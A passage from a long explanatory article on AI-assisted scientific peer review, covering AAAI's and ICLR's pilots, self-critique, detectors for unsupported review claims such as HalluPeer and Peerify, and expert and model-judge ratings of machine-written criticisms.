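It also looked for signs that the paper raised ethical concerns, identified its authors or broke conference rules, and it rated the review's apparent effort and overall quality. The organisers then read every review the model had flagged and found several papers that violated anonymity, for example through links to public websites, and a few with possible ethical problems such as software licence violations.

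The second model had only the review, not the paper, so it could detect a missing section or an insult but not a misread table.

In a separate check, Biswas and colleagues drew 100 reviews at random and ran their 1,356 citations through GPTZero, a commercial checking tool. It matched 1,346 to published work, marked eight as uncertain and labelled two as fake. The organisers looked up those ten and found that all the works existed, though one citation named the wrong venue. This is a strong result, because invented references are a well-known fault of machine-written text. But the check covered only whether the cited works exist, not whether they contain what the reviews attribute to them.

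Neither check tests what a review says about the submission. The tuning criticism of LeafSort would pass both because it doesn't identify anyone, contains no insults and has no citations. The system's only safeguard that compared the review with the paper was self-critique, in which the model judged a review it had written itself.

People could catch the remaining errors, but no one was specifically assigned to do so. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) addresses responsibility for wrong or harmful reviews by stating that humans make all decisions and that senior committee members must exclude harmful content. Authors could rebut the machine-written review as they would a human one, but only if their paper passed the first of two reviewing phases. The senior members who decided which papers advanced could already see the machine-written reviews, so a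 false criticism could have influenced a rejection before the authors could answer it.

### What authors and reviewers reported

AAAI invited authors, reviewers and chairs to rate individual human and machine-written reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Machine-written reviews were rated better on six of the nine statements that Biswas and colleagues compared. For eight of the nine, the table shows the average agreement for machine-written reviews minus that for human reviews.

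| Statement about the review | Difference |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| It gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| It gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |
| It made technical errors itself | +0.22 |
| It gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

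The last three rows list faults. Respondents thought the machine-written reviews found more errors and also made more. Both could follow from the reviews' thoroughness, since a review that raises more points has more chances both to catch errors and to make them. The survey did not count errors per criticism, so it can't show which kind of review made more reliable criticisms.

Respondents chose whether to take part, so people with strong opinions are probably overrepresented. Respondents also knew which reviews were machine-written. Reviewers and chairs supplied 71% of the ratings of machine-written reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews. If authors judge reviews of their own papers more harshly, this difference lowers the human average. The overall gaps are therefore less certain than the number of responses suggests.

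In 320 written comments, factual errors and misreadings were among the five most common complaints specific to the pilot. Biswas and colleagues report that the system misread some equations and tables, so the second version of each paper did not fully solve that problem. The most frequent complaint was poor judgement of novelty and significance. Respondents also objected to nitpicking, excessive length and a shallow grasp of particular fields.

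Among reviewers and chairs, 13.8% said the machine-written review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. This limited both the harm a false criticism could do and the benefit of a correct one.

AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system. Reviewers now see the machine-written review only after submitting their own, so a false criticism in it can no longer shape their first assessment, though it can still influence the discussion.

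### The feedback agent at ICLR 2025

ICLR has tried a second pass on reviews submitted by humans. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the trial in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026. Their agent looked for vague or unjustified comments, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent private suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

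The agent made five calls to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls each wrote a list of suggestions, a third merged the lists, a fourth acted as critic, and a fifth formatted the result. The critic's instructions, much like those of a self-critique, were to check every quotation and factual claim against the paper, correct errors, and remove what couldn't be corrected. The critic also removed nitpicks. It had to check the quotations by reading, without a program.

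Four automatic reliability tests followed, each using a language model. They rejected suggestions that

- only praised the reviewer
- addressed the paper's authors instead of the reviewer
- merely restated the reviewer's comment
- had the wrong format

If a set of suggestions failed the tests, the agent started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing. The tests screened out useless messages but, like AAAI's final checks, did not verify that statements about the paper were true. Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 18,946 received it. The agent judged 2,692 good enough already, and its suggestions for the other 829 failed the tests.

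Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the submissions into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for possible feedback. Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of control reviews. That comparison leaves out selected reviews that needed no feedback, so it isn't strictly between randomised groups. In the randomised comparison, selected reviews grew by 21 words on average and control reviews by 7. Authors' replies to selected reviews were 6% longer. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly.

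Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The writers of these reviews had all adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't cover writers who adopted fewer. No one measured whether the revised reviews contained fewer false statements.

The agent corrected reviewers' misreadings in rare cases. In one, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open language models. The agent pointed to a table with results for one Llama model, and the reviewer narrowed the question to a newer version and a particular dataset. The agent could challenge a reviewer's reading only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage exactly, which made it cautious, according to Thakkar and colleagues. This rule protected reviewers from false corrections, but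 it probably also left many of their errors in place. The check of NeurIPS 2021 reviews suggested that human reviewers may misread papers fairly often.

Asking for more detail can make a false criticism more convincing. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer complained that a paper ignored several earlier studies. The agent asked which aspects of those studies the authors should discuss, but did not mention whether the paper cited them. A reviewer who followed the advice would have written a fuller criticism, whether or not it was true. In the paper's surveys and interviews, reviewers who had used the tool welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement.

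### Does self-critique remove false claims?

No one seems to have measured how many false criticisms self-critique deletes or only softens in a machine-written review, or how many true ones it removes. Biswas and colleagues tested the five reviewing stages and the final review on papers with injected errors, but did not report results for the draft. For errors about a paper's significance, the dedicated stage caught 53% and the final review mentioned only 45%, so some true criticisms disappeared during drafting or self-critique.

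Research on other kinds of text gives reasons to doubt the value of a second pass. According to the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a revision's value depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked. A model that rereads a paper and interprets it the same way may just confirm its mistake. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that models revised their answers more often than people did, but made helpful and harmful revisions about equally often. A much larger share of people's revisions were improvements.

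A fresh start may help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and put five errors into each. The model then looked for the errors under different conditions:

| Condition | Share of findings that were real errors | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One review in the session that produced the text | 26.2% | 28.3% |
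| A second review in that session | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| One review in a new session with only the text | 31.5% | 27.1% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing twice in the old one, but its advantage over a single review in the old session was not statistically significant. Song also inserted the errors, and the model may find its own mistakes harder to see. For peer review, the result suggests giving the self-critique only the draft and the paper, without the notes that led to the draft. The self-critique would then lack useful material such as the results of code runs.

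Presenting the draft as someone else's work might make a model more willing to change it, but not necessarily for the better. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, models changed other people's answers far more often than their own, and those larger changes were less consistent.

A second pass can also fail by changing nothing. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) treats revision as a series of decisions about individual criticisms, including whether to delete or narrow a serious accusation that the paper under review doesn't justify. In one version of its system, the refinement step left every original criticism unchanged because it processed only criticisms that already had a provisional decision. Anyone who runs a self-critique should therefore compare the draft with the final review to check that the step has an effect.

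In the more promising designs, the second pass tries to refute each criticism. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system that writes research papers and reviews its own manuscripts. The system must quote the passage that each objection challenges. It then discards the objection if the problem isn't there, if the manuscript deals with it elsewhere, or if it lies outside the paper's scope. Checking the rest of the manuscript should remove the ablation criticism of LeafSort, provided the check includes Appendix B.

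Filtering can make a review miss real faults. *PaperJury* (2026) compares systems that look for major faults in 12 papers, using lists of faults from expert panels. A simple generator without filtering found 72.1% of the faults on the experts' lists, the highest share of any system, but only 34.1% of the faults it reported were on those lists. The PaperJury system, which examines each issue before acting on it, had a better balance of precision and recall on all 12 papers.

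Because AAAI saved the output of every stage, its organisers could run the missing test on peer reviews. Experts would check each criticism in a sample of drafts against the paper, without knowing which ones the self-critique had changed, then trace what happened to it in the final review. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* adds a useful control, pairs of nearly identical papers in which only one has the fault. Suppose a second LeafSort paper said the authors chose their settings on the test images. Self-critique should delete the tuning criticism from the review of the original paper and keep it in the review of the second. A model that had merely learned to say less would delete it from both.

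## Detectors that look for unsupported claims

A detector is a separate model or program that takes a finished review and the paper and decides which of the review's statements the paper supports. It works the same way whoever wrote the review. In self-critique, by contrast, the model that wrote the review also judges it, so it can repeat its own misreading. The two main test sets for detectors, *HalluPeer* and *Peerify*, both start from reviews that people submitted to conferences.

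### Splitting, retrieving and judging

*Peerispect* (2026) describes a working detector that highlights its evidence inside the manuscript for editors. *Peerify* tests the same three-step design:

1. **Splitting:** a language model breaks the review into single claims that make sense on their own.
2. **Retrieval:** a program cuts the paper into passages, ranks them by similarity to the claim and keeps the best few.
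3. **Judgement:** a model compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined.

A review of LeafSort contains the sentence "Without an ablation, the modest gains are unconvincing." The splitting step should extract the claim "The paper has no ablation" and set aside the opinion about the gains. The retrieval step should then find Appendix B, and the judge should label the claim "not supported".

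Each step can fail, and the detector never checks a claim that the splitting step misses. *Peerify* splits reviews into claims with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that recovered only 59% of the claims on a reference list. OpenAI's o4-mini recovered 82% but cost about $0.29 per review.

*Peerify* tested retrieval with claims taken from the papers themselves, so that the section holding the evidence was known. According to an earlier draft, the best method put the right section among its first ten passages in only 53% of cases. o4-mini judged 90.4% of the claims correctly with those passages and 98.8% with the right paragraph. Accuracy fell less than the retrieval failures would suggest, probably because papers repeat their main points.

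In the later version, the researchers inspected 150 errors on these easy claims. Retrieval had missed the evidence in 54 of them. In 83, the judge had the right passage but rejected the claim over a fine detail, such as an exact count that the passage didn't repeat.

This design works badly for claims that a paper lacks something, because ten passages can't show that it is missing from the rest of the paper. Giving the judge the whole paper avoids the problem but costs more. Arabzadeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, in *From Doxa to Logos in Scientific Peer Review*, describe running Peerispect for editors. They found that reviewers' claims are often short and implicit, which makes them hard to match with evidence, and that using an expensive model on every claim is too slow and costly for a large conference.

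### Why summaries are easier to check

Many existing detectors were built for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents. A faithful summary adds nothing to its source, so a detector can check whether some passage implies, or entails, each sentence. This check can fail for criticisms because a good criticism does add something. No passage in the LeafSort paper implies that the results table contradicts the abstract, so a strict entailment test would reject the Garden criticism even though it is true.

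Reviews also mix fact and opinion, as in the sentence about the modest gains, and their evidence is often in several places. The evidence for the Garden criticism, for example, is split between the abstract and a row of the table.

Entailment models never exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.24 on *Peerify*'s claims. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and averages over the labels. The best language models reached 0.45 to 0.50 on the claims that a paper can settle. The entailment models have no label for partial support, and they could read only 512 tokens, which cut off most of the retrieved evidence.

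### HalluPeer's nine families of error

*HalluPeer* counts a review claim as hallucinated if it is "unsupported by, or incorrect with respect to, the submitted paper". Tone, views on novelty and other opinions don't count. The researchers began with nine families of error from earlier work on hallucination. The examples below come from real NeurIPS 2024 reviews in which they confirmed an error.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
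|---|---|---|
| Number | A figure differs from the paper's | The reviewer asks why a threshold is 0.5, but the authors set it to 0.2 |
| Entity | One name replaces another | The reviewer names the language model Phi-3, but the authors used Phi-2 |
| False concatenation | Facts about separate things run together | The reviewer links a "minimax" strategy to cooperative games and alleges a contradiction, but the authors wrote "maximax" |
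| Attribution failure | A result or statement has the wrong source or content | The reviewer complains that a figure shows only one object being added, but it also shows other kinds of edit |
| Overgeneralisation | A true statement becomes too broad | The reviewer extends results on one kind of image generator to generative models in general |
| Reasoning error | The logic is wrong | The reviewer describes the method as minimising a quantity that the authors maximise |
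| Hyperbole | A true statement becomes an exaggeration | The reviewer calls most rival methods less accurate, but several are more accurate |
| Temporal | Tense, date or degree of certainty is wrong | None among the confirmed cases |
| Context-based meaning error | A term has the wrong sense | The reviewer calls the "evidence lower bound" an upper bound |

Several of these are slips in descriptions or praise, which do the authors little harm. The maximax error is worse because the reviewer used it to claim that the paper contradicts itself. The example about the figure is debatable, since the reviewer may have meant that the figure never shows several objects being added at once, which could be true.

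### How the errors got into the reviews

*HalluPeer* inserts artificial errors because real ones are rare and take expertise to find. It draws on 12,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2024, with 38,063 reviews.

Three language models first divided the nine families into narrower types, and people merged the duplicates. "Number", for instance, leads to "year discrepancy" and then to "citation year substitution". The result was 205 specific types, each with an instruction for producing the error. The insertion then had four steps:

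1. A model kept only the reviews whose main points agreed with the meta-review, as a rough safeguard against reviews that were already wrong.
2. For each sentence, a model worked out which types could apply. A number error, for example, needs a sentence that contains a number.
3. Qwen3-32B rewrote the sentence according to the instruction and changed as little else as possible.
4. A model compared the two sentences and discarded the new one if it meant the same as the old one.

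The last step shows that the meaning changed, but not that the new sentence is false. Suppose a reviewer of LeafSort wrote "The gain on Coast is 4.4 points" and the rewrite was "The gain on Meadow is 3.2 points." The meaning has changed, but the new sentence is also true. Some of the inserted "errors" may therefore be correct statements, and *HalluPeer* does not estimate how many.

### Results on inserted errors

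The test set has three tasks. In detection, the model decides whether a review or a sentence contains an inserted error. In classification, it names the error's family. In localisation, it marks the words that are wrong.

The researchers report detection partly as a Matthews correlation, which takes account of both kinds of correct answer and both kinds of mistake:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

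Here *TP* is the number of errors the detector caught, *FP* the number of false alarms, *FN* the number of errors it missed and *TN* the number of sound texts it did not flag. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The table gives results for NeurIPS 2024 papers.

| Detector | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| True-NLI, an entailment model | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a consistency checker | 0.02 | 0.26 |
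| GPT-5.2, with instructions only | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, with instructions only | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training on *HalluPeer* | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, after training on *HalluPeer* | 0.81 | 0.87 |

None of the four off-the-shelf verifiers scored above 0.03 on whole reviews, which is barely better than chance. GPT-5.2 mostly erred by flagging too many reviews. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 80% of them, although only about half contained an inserted error. Whole reviews are harder to check than single sentences because they contain many legitimate criticisms that a detector can mistake for errors.

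The same gap appears on the other tasks. On whole reviews, the best model without training reached a macro-F1 of 0.19 for naming the family, compared with 0.59 for the trained Qwen3-32B. For marking exactly the right words, the figures were 0.46 and 0.86. Wrong numbers and names were relatively easy to classify, while exaggeration was almost impossible to classify without training.

A model trained on artificial errors could learn to recognise traces of the program that made them. The researchers tested this with errors inserted by two other models, and the scores hardly changed. But the new errors followed the same instructions and were still small edits to a single sentence. The training inputs were also capped at 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, which is shorter than most conference papers. The trained model may therefore partly detect sentences that sound altered. Giving it the wrong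 paper would test this, because a detector that compares the review with the paper should then do much worse.

### The test on real reviews

Two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the submissions, without seeing any detector's output, and found errors in 20. *HalluPeer* then ran detectors on the same reviews and reported rates per review. The trained Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 252 of the 1,141 reviews in which the experts found no errors, a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. The precision column below is calculated from the published counts.

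| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, instructions only | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, instructions only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews, of which 20 contained an error, a precision of 7.4%. Its Matthews correlation on these reviews works out at 0.24, far below the 0.81 it reached on inserted errors. Training also helped much less than the earlier results would suggest. The trained model found one more error than the untrained model and raised 85 fewer false alarms.

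Precision is low mainly because errors are rare. If a detector finds every error and raises false alarms on 22.1% of sound reviews, its precision is

*p* / (*p* + 0.221 × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of reviews that contain an error. With *p* at 1.7%, this gives 7%. If half the reviews contained an error, the same detector would have a precision of 82%. It could therefore be much more useful on a batch of poor machine-written reviews, but *HalluPeer* did not test any.

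The researchers propose the trained model as a first filter, which would leave a person or a stronger model 272 reviews to read instead of 1,161. The model found all 20 errors, but its true detection rate could be lower, since a detector that catches 86% of errors would find all 20 about one time in twenty. Claude Opus 4.7 looks like the better choice for most editors because it flagged only three sound reviews, though it missed three errors.

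### When a reviewer quotes an exaggeration

*HalluPeer* inspected flagged reviews by hand and found that some false alarms occurred because the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated or unsupported claim from the paper under review, and the detector had treated the claim as the reviewer's own error.

This could happen to the Garden criticism, "The abstract claims a gain on all four datasets, but the results table shows a loss on Garden." If the splitter drops "The abstract claims," it produces the claim "LeafSort gains on all four datasets." The judge finds the loss on Garden in the table and labels the claim false. The detector has then flagged the only true criticism in the review because of an exaggeration in the paper's abstract.

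A splitter could avoid this by keeping the source inside the claim, as in "The abstract states that LeafSort gains on all four datasets." The judge would then find that statement in the abstract. This works when the reviewer names the source, but it helps less with "The method does not really gain on all four datasets", where the detector has to recognise that the reviewer is disputing the paper's claim.

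### Claims from real exchanges

*Peerify* uses 800 claims that real reviewers made about 84 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024, with no errors inserted. Two language models labelled each claim twice, once from the authors' reply and once from the paper, and a person settled their disagreements.

| Source of the labels | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not determined |
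|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' reply | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| Paper | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

The paper did not contain enough information to settle 359 of the claims (45%), which suggests that a detector that reads only the paper cannot check a large share of a review. The two sets of labels agreed on only 175 claims. An author's reply is weak evidence of whether a claim is right, because authors want their papers accepted and may dispute a valid point or politely concede part of a bad one.

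Detectors scored badly against both sets of labels. Against the labels from the paper, the best model with the full text scored 44.2%, slightly less than the 44.9% it would have scored by answering "not determined" every time. With retrieved passages instead of the full text, o4-mini scored 51.4%.

Two people also labelled 300 of the claims by hand, and no detector matched more than 38% of their labels, compared with 36% for always answering "partially supported". This result probably understates the detectors' ability. The hand labels are distributed much like the labels from the authors' replies, with 107 claims partially supported and only 38 undetermined. If the annotators relied on those replies, they had evidence that the detectors lacked. The five models tested were also small, such as o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.7's result on *HalluPeer* suggests that stronger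 models may do much better.

### Two error rates for human reviewers

In *HalluPeer*, experts found an error in 1.7% of real reviews. Liu and colleagues checked NeurIPS 2021 reviews with a model that had to quote the reviewed paper to refute a criticism, and the model refuted 18.2% of concrete criticisms.

The first figure is a share of reviews and the second is a share of criticisms, and the gap widens when both are counted per review. The checker judged 5,527 concrete criticisms of 101 papers, and papers in that collection had nearly eight reviews each. That is about seven criticisms per review, so the average review contained more than one that the checker refuted. The *HalluPeer* experts found an error in one of 58 reviews.

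The studies largely counted different errors. Of the 1,164 claims that the checker refuted, including some that were not concrete, 89.1% assumed that something was missing from the paper. *HalluPeer*'s definition covers such claims, and its introduction gives a false report of a missing baseline as an example, but nearly all its confirmed cases are misstatements of what the paper contains. If claims that something was missing are excluded, about 127 of the checker's refutations remain, or roughly one for every six reviews, which is still about nine times the *HalluPeer* rate.

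Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each study searched. The checker looked for a passage that contradicted each criticism. The *HalluPeer* experts had to notice errors while reading, which is hard when the evidence is a sentence in an appendix, so their 1.7% is probably too low. The 18.2% may be too high, because the checker read the final papers instead of the submissions. The reviews also came from different years.

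If the experts missed errors, some of the trained detector's 252 apparent false alarms were correct and its precision was above 7%. The researchers also examined 200 cases that the detector had flagged in a larger set of NeurIPS 2024 reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%), which gives little sign of higher precision. But in this inspection too, they may have overlooked false claims that a paper lacks something, so an editor who mainly wants to catch those can't rely on *HalluPeer*'s scores.

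## How often experts find the criticisms correct

Detectors and automatic checks estimate from the text how many criticisms are wrong, but a scientist who knows the subject can also judge whether a criticism makes sense in the field. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

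### Three questions in order

Just over half of the scientists were faculty members, and all of them rated papers in their own subfield. The models read the version of each manuscript posted before review, which the human reviewers also saw. The check of NeurIPS 2021 reviews, which found 18.2% of criticisms refuted, did not have the advantage of using the version reviewers saw.

The researchers split the human reviews into single criticisms by hand, following the reviewers' own bullets and numbering. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average. The models' reviews contained 4.2, because the prompt allowed at most five. The scientists then answered up to three questions about each criticism:

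1. **Correctness:** "Is the main point of the criticism correct and clearly stated?" Anyone with a slight doubt had to answer no, so a true but muddled criticism also fails.
2. **Significance:** Does it address an important aspect of the paper? The answers were "significant", "marginally significant" (a typo, for example) and "not significant".
3. **Evidence:** Do evidence or concrete reasoning support the main point well enough?

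The scientists answered the second question only for criticisms they rated correct, and the third only for correct criticisms they rated at least marginally significant. GPT-5.2's criticisms received 442 ratings, including some from a second scientist. In 384 of these, the criticism was rated correct. In 354 of those 384 it was also rated at least marginally significant, and in 345 of those 354 its evidence was rated sufficient. The evidence score therefore leaves out criticisms rated incorrect or not significant.

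### The results

The table shows averages across papers. The scientist who rated a paper's reviews also chose its best and worst human reviewer. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, had the top rating for significance and had sufficient evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
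| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear almost twice as often as the best human reviewer's (13.8% against 7.7%), but it scored about 12 points higher on all three criteria together (95% interval 3 to 20). On that combined measure, Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the best human, and all three models scored higher than the worst human. On correctness alone, none of the models differed significantly from the worst human.

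GPT-5.2's lead comes mainly from significance. The scientists gave the top significance rating to 68% of its correct criticisms and 53% of the best human reviewer's. The evidence question made little difference, because 259 of GPT-5.2's 260 significant criticisms also had sufficient evidence. Without that question, its lead would shrink from 10.8 to 8.8 points, counted per criticism.

The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models too. The researchers say it held the models to a stricter standard, but it also made them submit only their strongest points, while human reviewers listed typos and small requests alongside serious objections. In total, the best human reviewers made more than twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did (544 ratings against 259).

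That may explain why the scientists were less impressed when they compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, Claude on 32.1% and Gemini on 30.3%. Against the worst human reviewer, the figures were 73.4%, 68.8% and 59.6%.

The scientists also knew which reviews were machine-written, because the rating sheet labelled them. This could have biased the ratings in either direction.

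### How far the scientists agreed

A second scientist rated the reviews of 27 papers, so 908 criticisms had two ratings. The two scientists agreed on correctness for 85.8% of these criticisms, on significance for 59.9% and on evidence for 88.0%.

The first and last figures are less impressive than they look, because most criticisms are correct. Two people who each called 90% of criticisms correct at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

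*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.28 for correctness, 0.31 for significance and 0.12 for evidence. The researchers prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates, and it gives 0.82, 0.44 and 0.86.

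The scientists agreed that most criticisms are correct, but they agreed much less on which ones are wrong. Their agreement on correctness was higher for the models' criticisms (kappa 0.47) than for the human ones (0.12), so the models' mistakes may be easier to recognise. Raw agreement was lowest on significance, the source of GPT-5.2's lead.

### Good quotations in a wrong criticism

A criticism can quote a paper exactly and still be wrong, either about the standard the paper should meet or about whether the paper meets it.

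Claude Opus 4.5 criticized the study of air pollution in China for failing to meet a standard that the study had met. The standard was sound, since climate models of this kind underestimate pollution in East Asia.

GPT-5.2 applied the wrong standard to a particle physics paper. It quoted a passage saying that the authors had fixed some settings of their analysis from simulations, and objected that outsiders could not reproduce the result because neither the settings nor the fitting model had been published. The expert agreed that the information was missing, but called the comment irrelevant because the CERN laboratory keeps such material internally and authors there are not normally expected to publish it. Searching the paper would not have exposed the mistake, because there was no reason to state this custom in it.

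Of the scientists' 260 written comments, 54 described ignorance of a field's customs, the most common weakness. Excessive demands and false claims that content was missing came next, followed by repetition among the three models (28 comments). In nine comments, scientists complained that a model had cited evidence published after the authors posted their manuscript. Such evidence can be genuine and relevant, but the authors could not have known about it.

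The scientists also left 132 comments on strengths. They most often praised the models' attention to statistics (45 comments) and their reading of the authors' code (28). Another 15 comments praised them for noticing contradictions between sections, the same kind of fault as the Garden discrepancy in the LeafSort paper. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in a physics paper with the code and found that the text didn't make clear which of two versions the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly, because it takes too long.

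### How much the models repeat one another

The researchers counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same objection to the same part of the paper. They used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and adjusted the results for its error rate on 164 pairs they had labelled by hand. The criticisms were similar in 20.9% of pairs from two different models, 5.1% of pairs from a human and a model, and 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers.

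The overlap figure for humans is uncertain (95% interval 0 to 7.7%). It was 6.0% before the adjustment, and the hand-labelled set contained no pairs from two humans. Even before the adjustment, the models overlapped more than three times as often as the humans. Part of that gap comes from length, since two short lists of major problems are more likely to overlap than two long lists that include minor ones.

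One model's review contained 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same share as another human's review (25.8%). Three models together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same objection in only 46.3% of cases. Authors who received three machine-written reviews would therefore miss about half of the criticisms three human reviewers would have made.

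Human reviewers had not raised 26.0% of the models' criticisms. The experts found 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that humans had also raised, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also found that machine-written conference reviews were more alike than human ones. Its researchers generated reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were in wording and content. On a scale where 1 means identical, machine-written reviews averaged 0.882 and human reviews 0.811. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews recurred in even 1%.

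### A model as the judge

Expert ratings are expensive, so the *Nature*-family researchers tested whether models could supply them. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, on significance 56.7% and on evidence 85.6%, about as often as the scientists agreed with one another. The researchers then built PeerReview Bench, a test on 78 papers in which a model judges the criticisms in new machine-written reviews on correctness, significance and evidence. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that pass on all three. Recall is the share of expert-approved human criticisms that the machine reviewer also raises.

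For three reviewing models, the judge's verdicts can be set beside those of the scientists:

| Reviewing model | Passed all three, scientists | Passed all three, model judge | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% | 37.7% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark used a slightly newer version of the reviewing software, but the 29-point difference for GPT-5.2 is too large to dismiss. The model judge seems to have been much more lenient than the scientists, especially towards GPT-5.2, and the researchers list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among its faults. A judge can agree with experts on most individual criticisms and still be biased overall if most of its errors are in the same direction.

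GPT-5.4 had the highest precision of the twelve models tested, at 93.8%, but that doesn't mean experts would accept nearly all of its criticisms. It also found only 26.6% of the good criticisms made by humans. The same caution about precision applies to the researchers' own reviewing service, CMU Paper Reviewer, which scored 95.5% against 59.8% and 57.6% for two rival services. The same team set up both the benchmark and the judge used in that comparison.

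### King and Worthington's comparison

King and Worthington relied more on a model judge and reached a stronger conclusion. They took 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. The papers had 134 human reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received high or very high in quality.

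Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, first with only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, then with a prompt written for a model and access to web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the machine-written and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of pairs without knowing which review was machine-written.

The machine-written reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviewers.

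Because King and Worthington expected readers to question the model judge, they chose one from a different company than the reviewer model, repeated the comparison after rewriting the human reviews in the machine's style, and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript.

### Objections to the comparison

Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that AI systems think alike, so one model's approval of another's review is weak evidence. He also doubts that the editors could assess scientific depth, because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would.

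For the first objection he cites *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which came out months before King and Worthington's study and does not discuss it. Its evidence is about models as reviewers, but it is also relevant to models as judges. Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Some of that gap may come from inconsistency among the human reviewers, since noise in scores weakens their correlation with other scores.

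The researchers also had GPT models rewrite 60 papers without adding any experiments, and AI reviewers then raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. GPT reviewers tended to raise scores more than Claude did, which supports King and Worthington's choice of a judge from another company. But Claude also raised more scores than it lowered, so that choice reduces the bias without removing it.

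Rewriting the human reviews in the machine's style controls for a judge's preference for that style, but not for mistakes about what matters that the judge and the reviewer share. If Claude and GPT both treat releasing the fitting model as a requirement for every paper, a GPT judge will score Claude's review higher for making this criticism of a particle physics paper. Checking the claims against the manuscript would not reveal the problem, because the paper does not release the model.

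That may be one reason why King and Worthington found fewer errors in machine-written reviews than in human ones, while the *Nature*-family scientists found more errors in them than in the best human reviews. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the three models that the scientists rated. Having the same scientists rate reviews by Opus 4.8 would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

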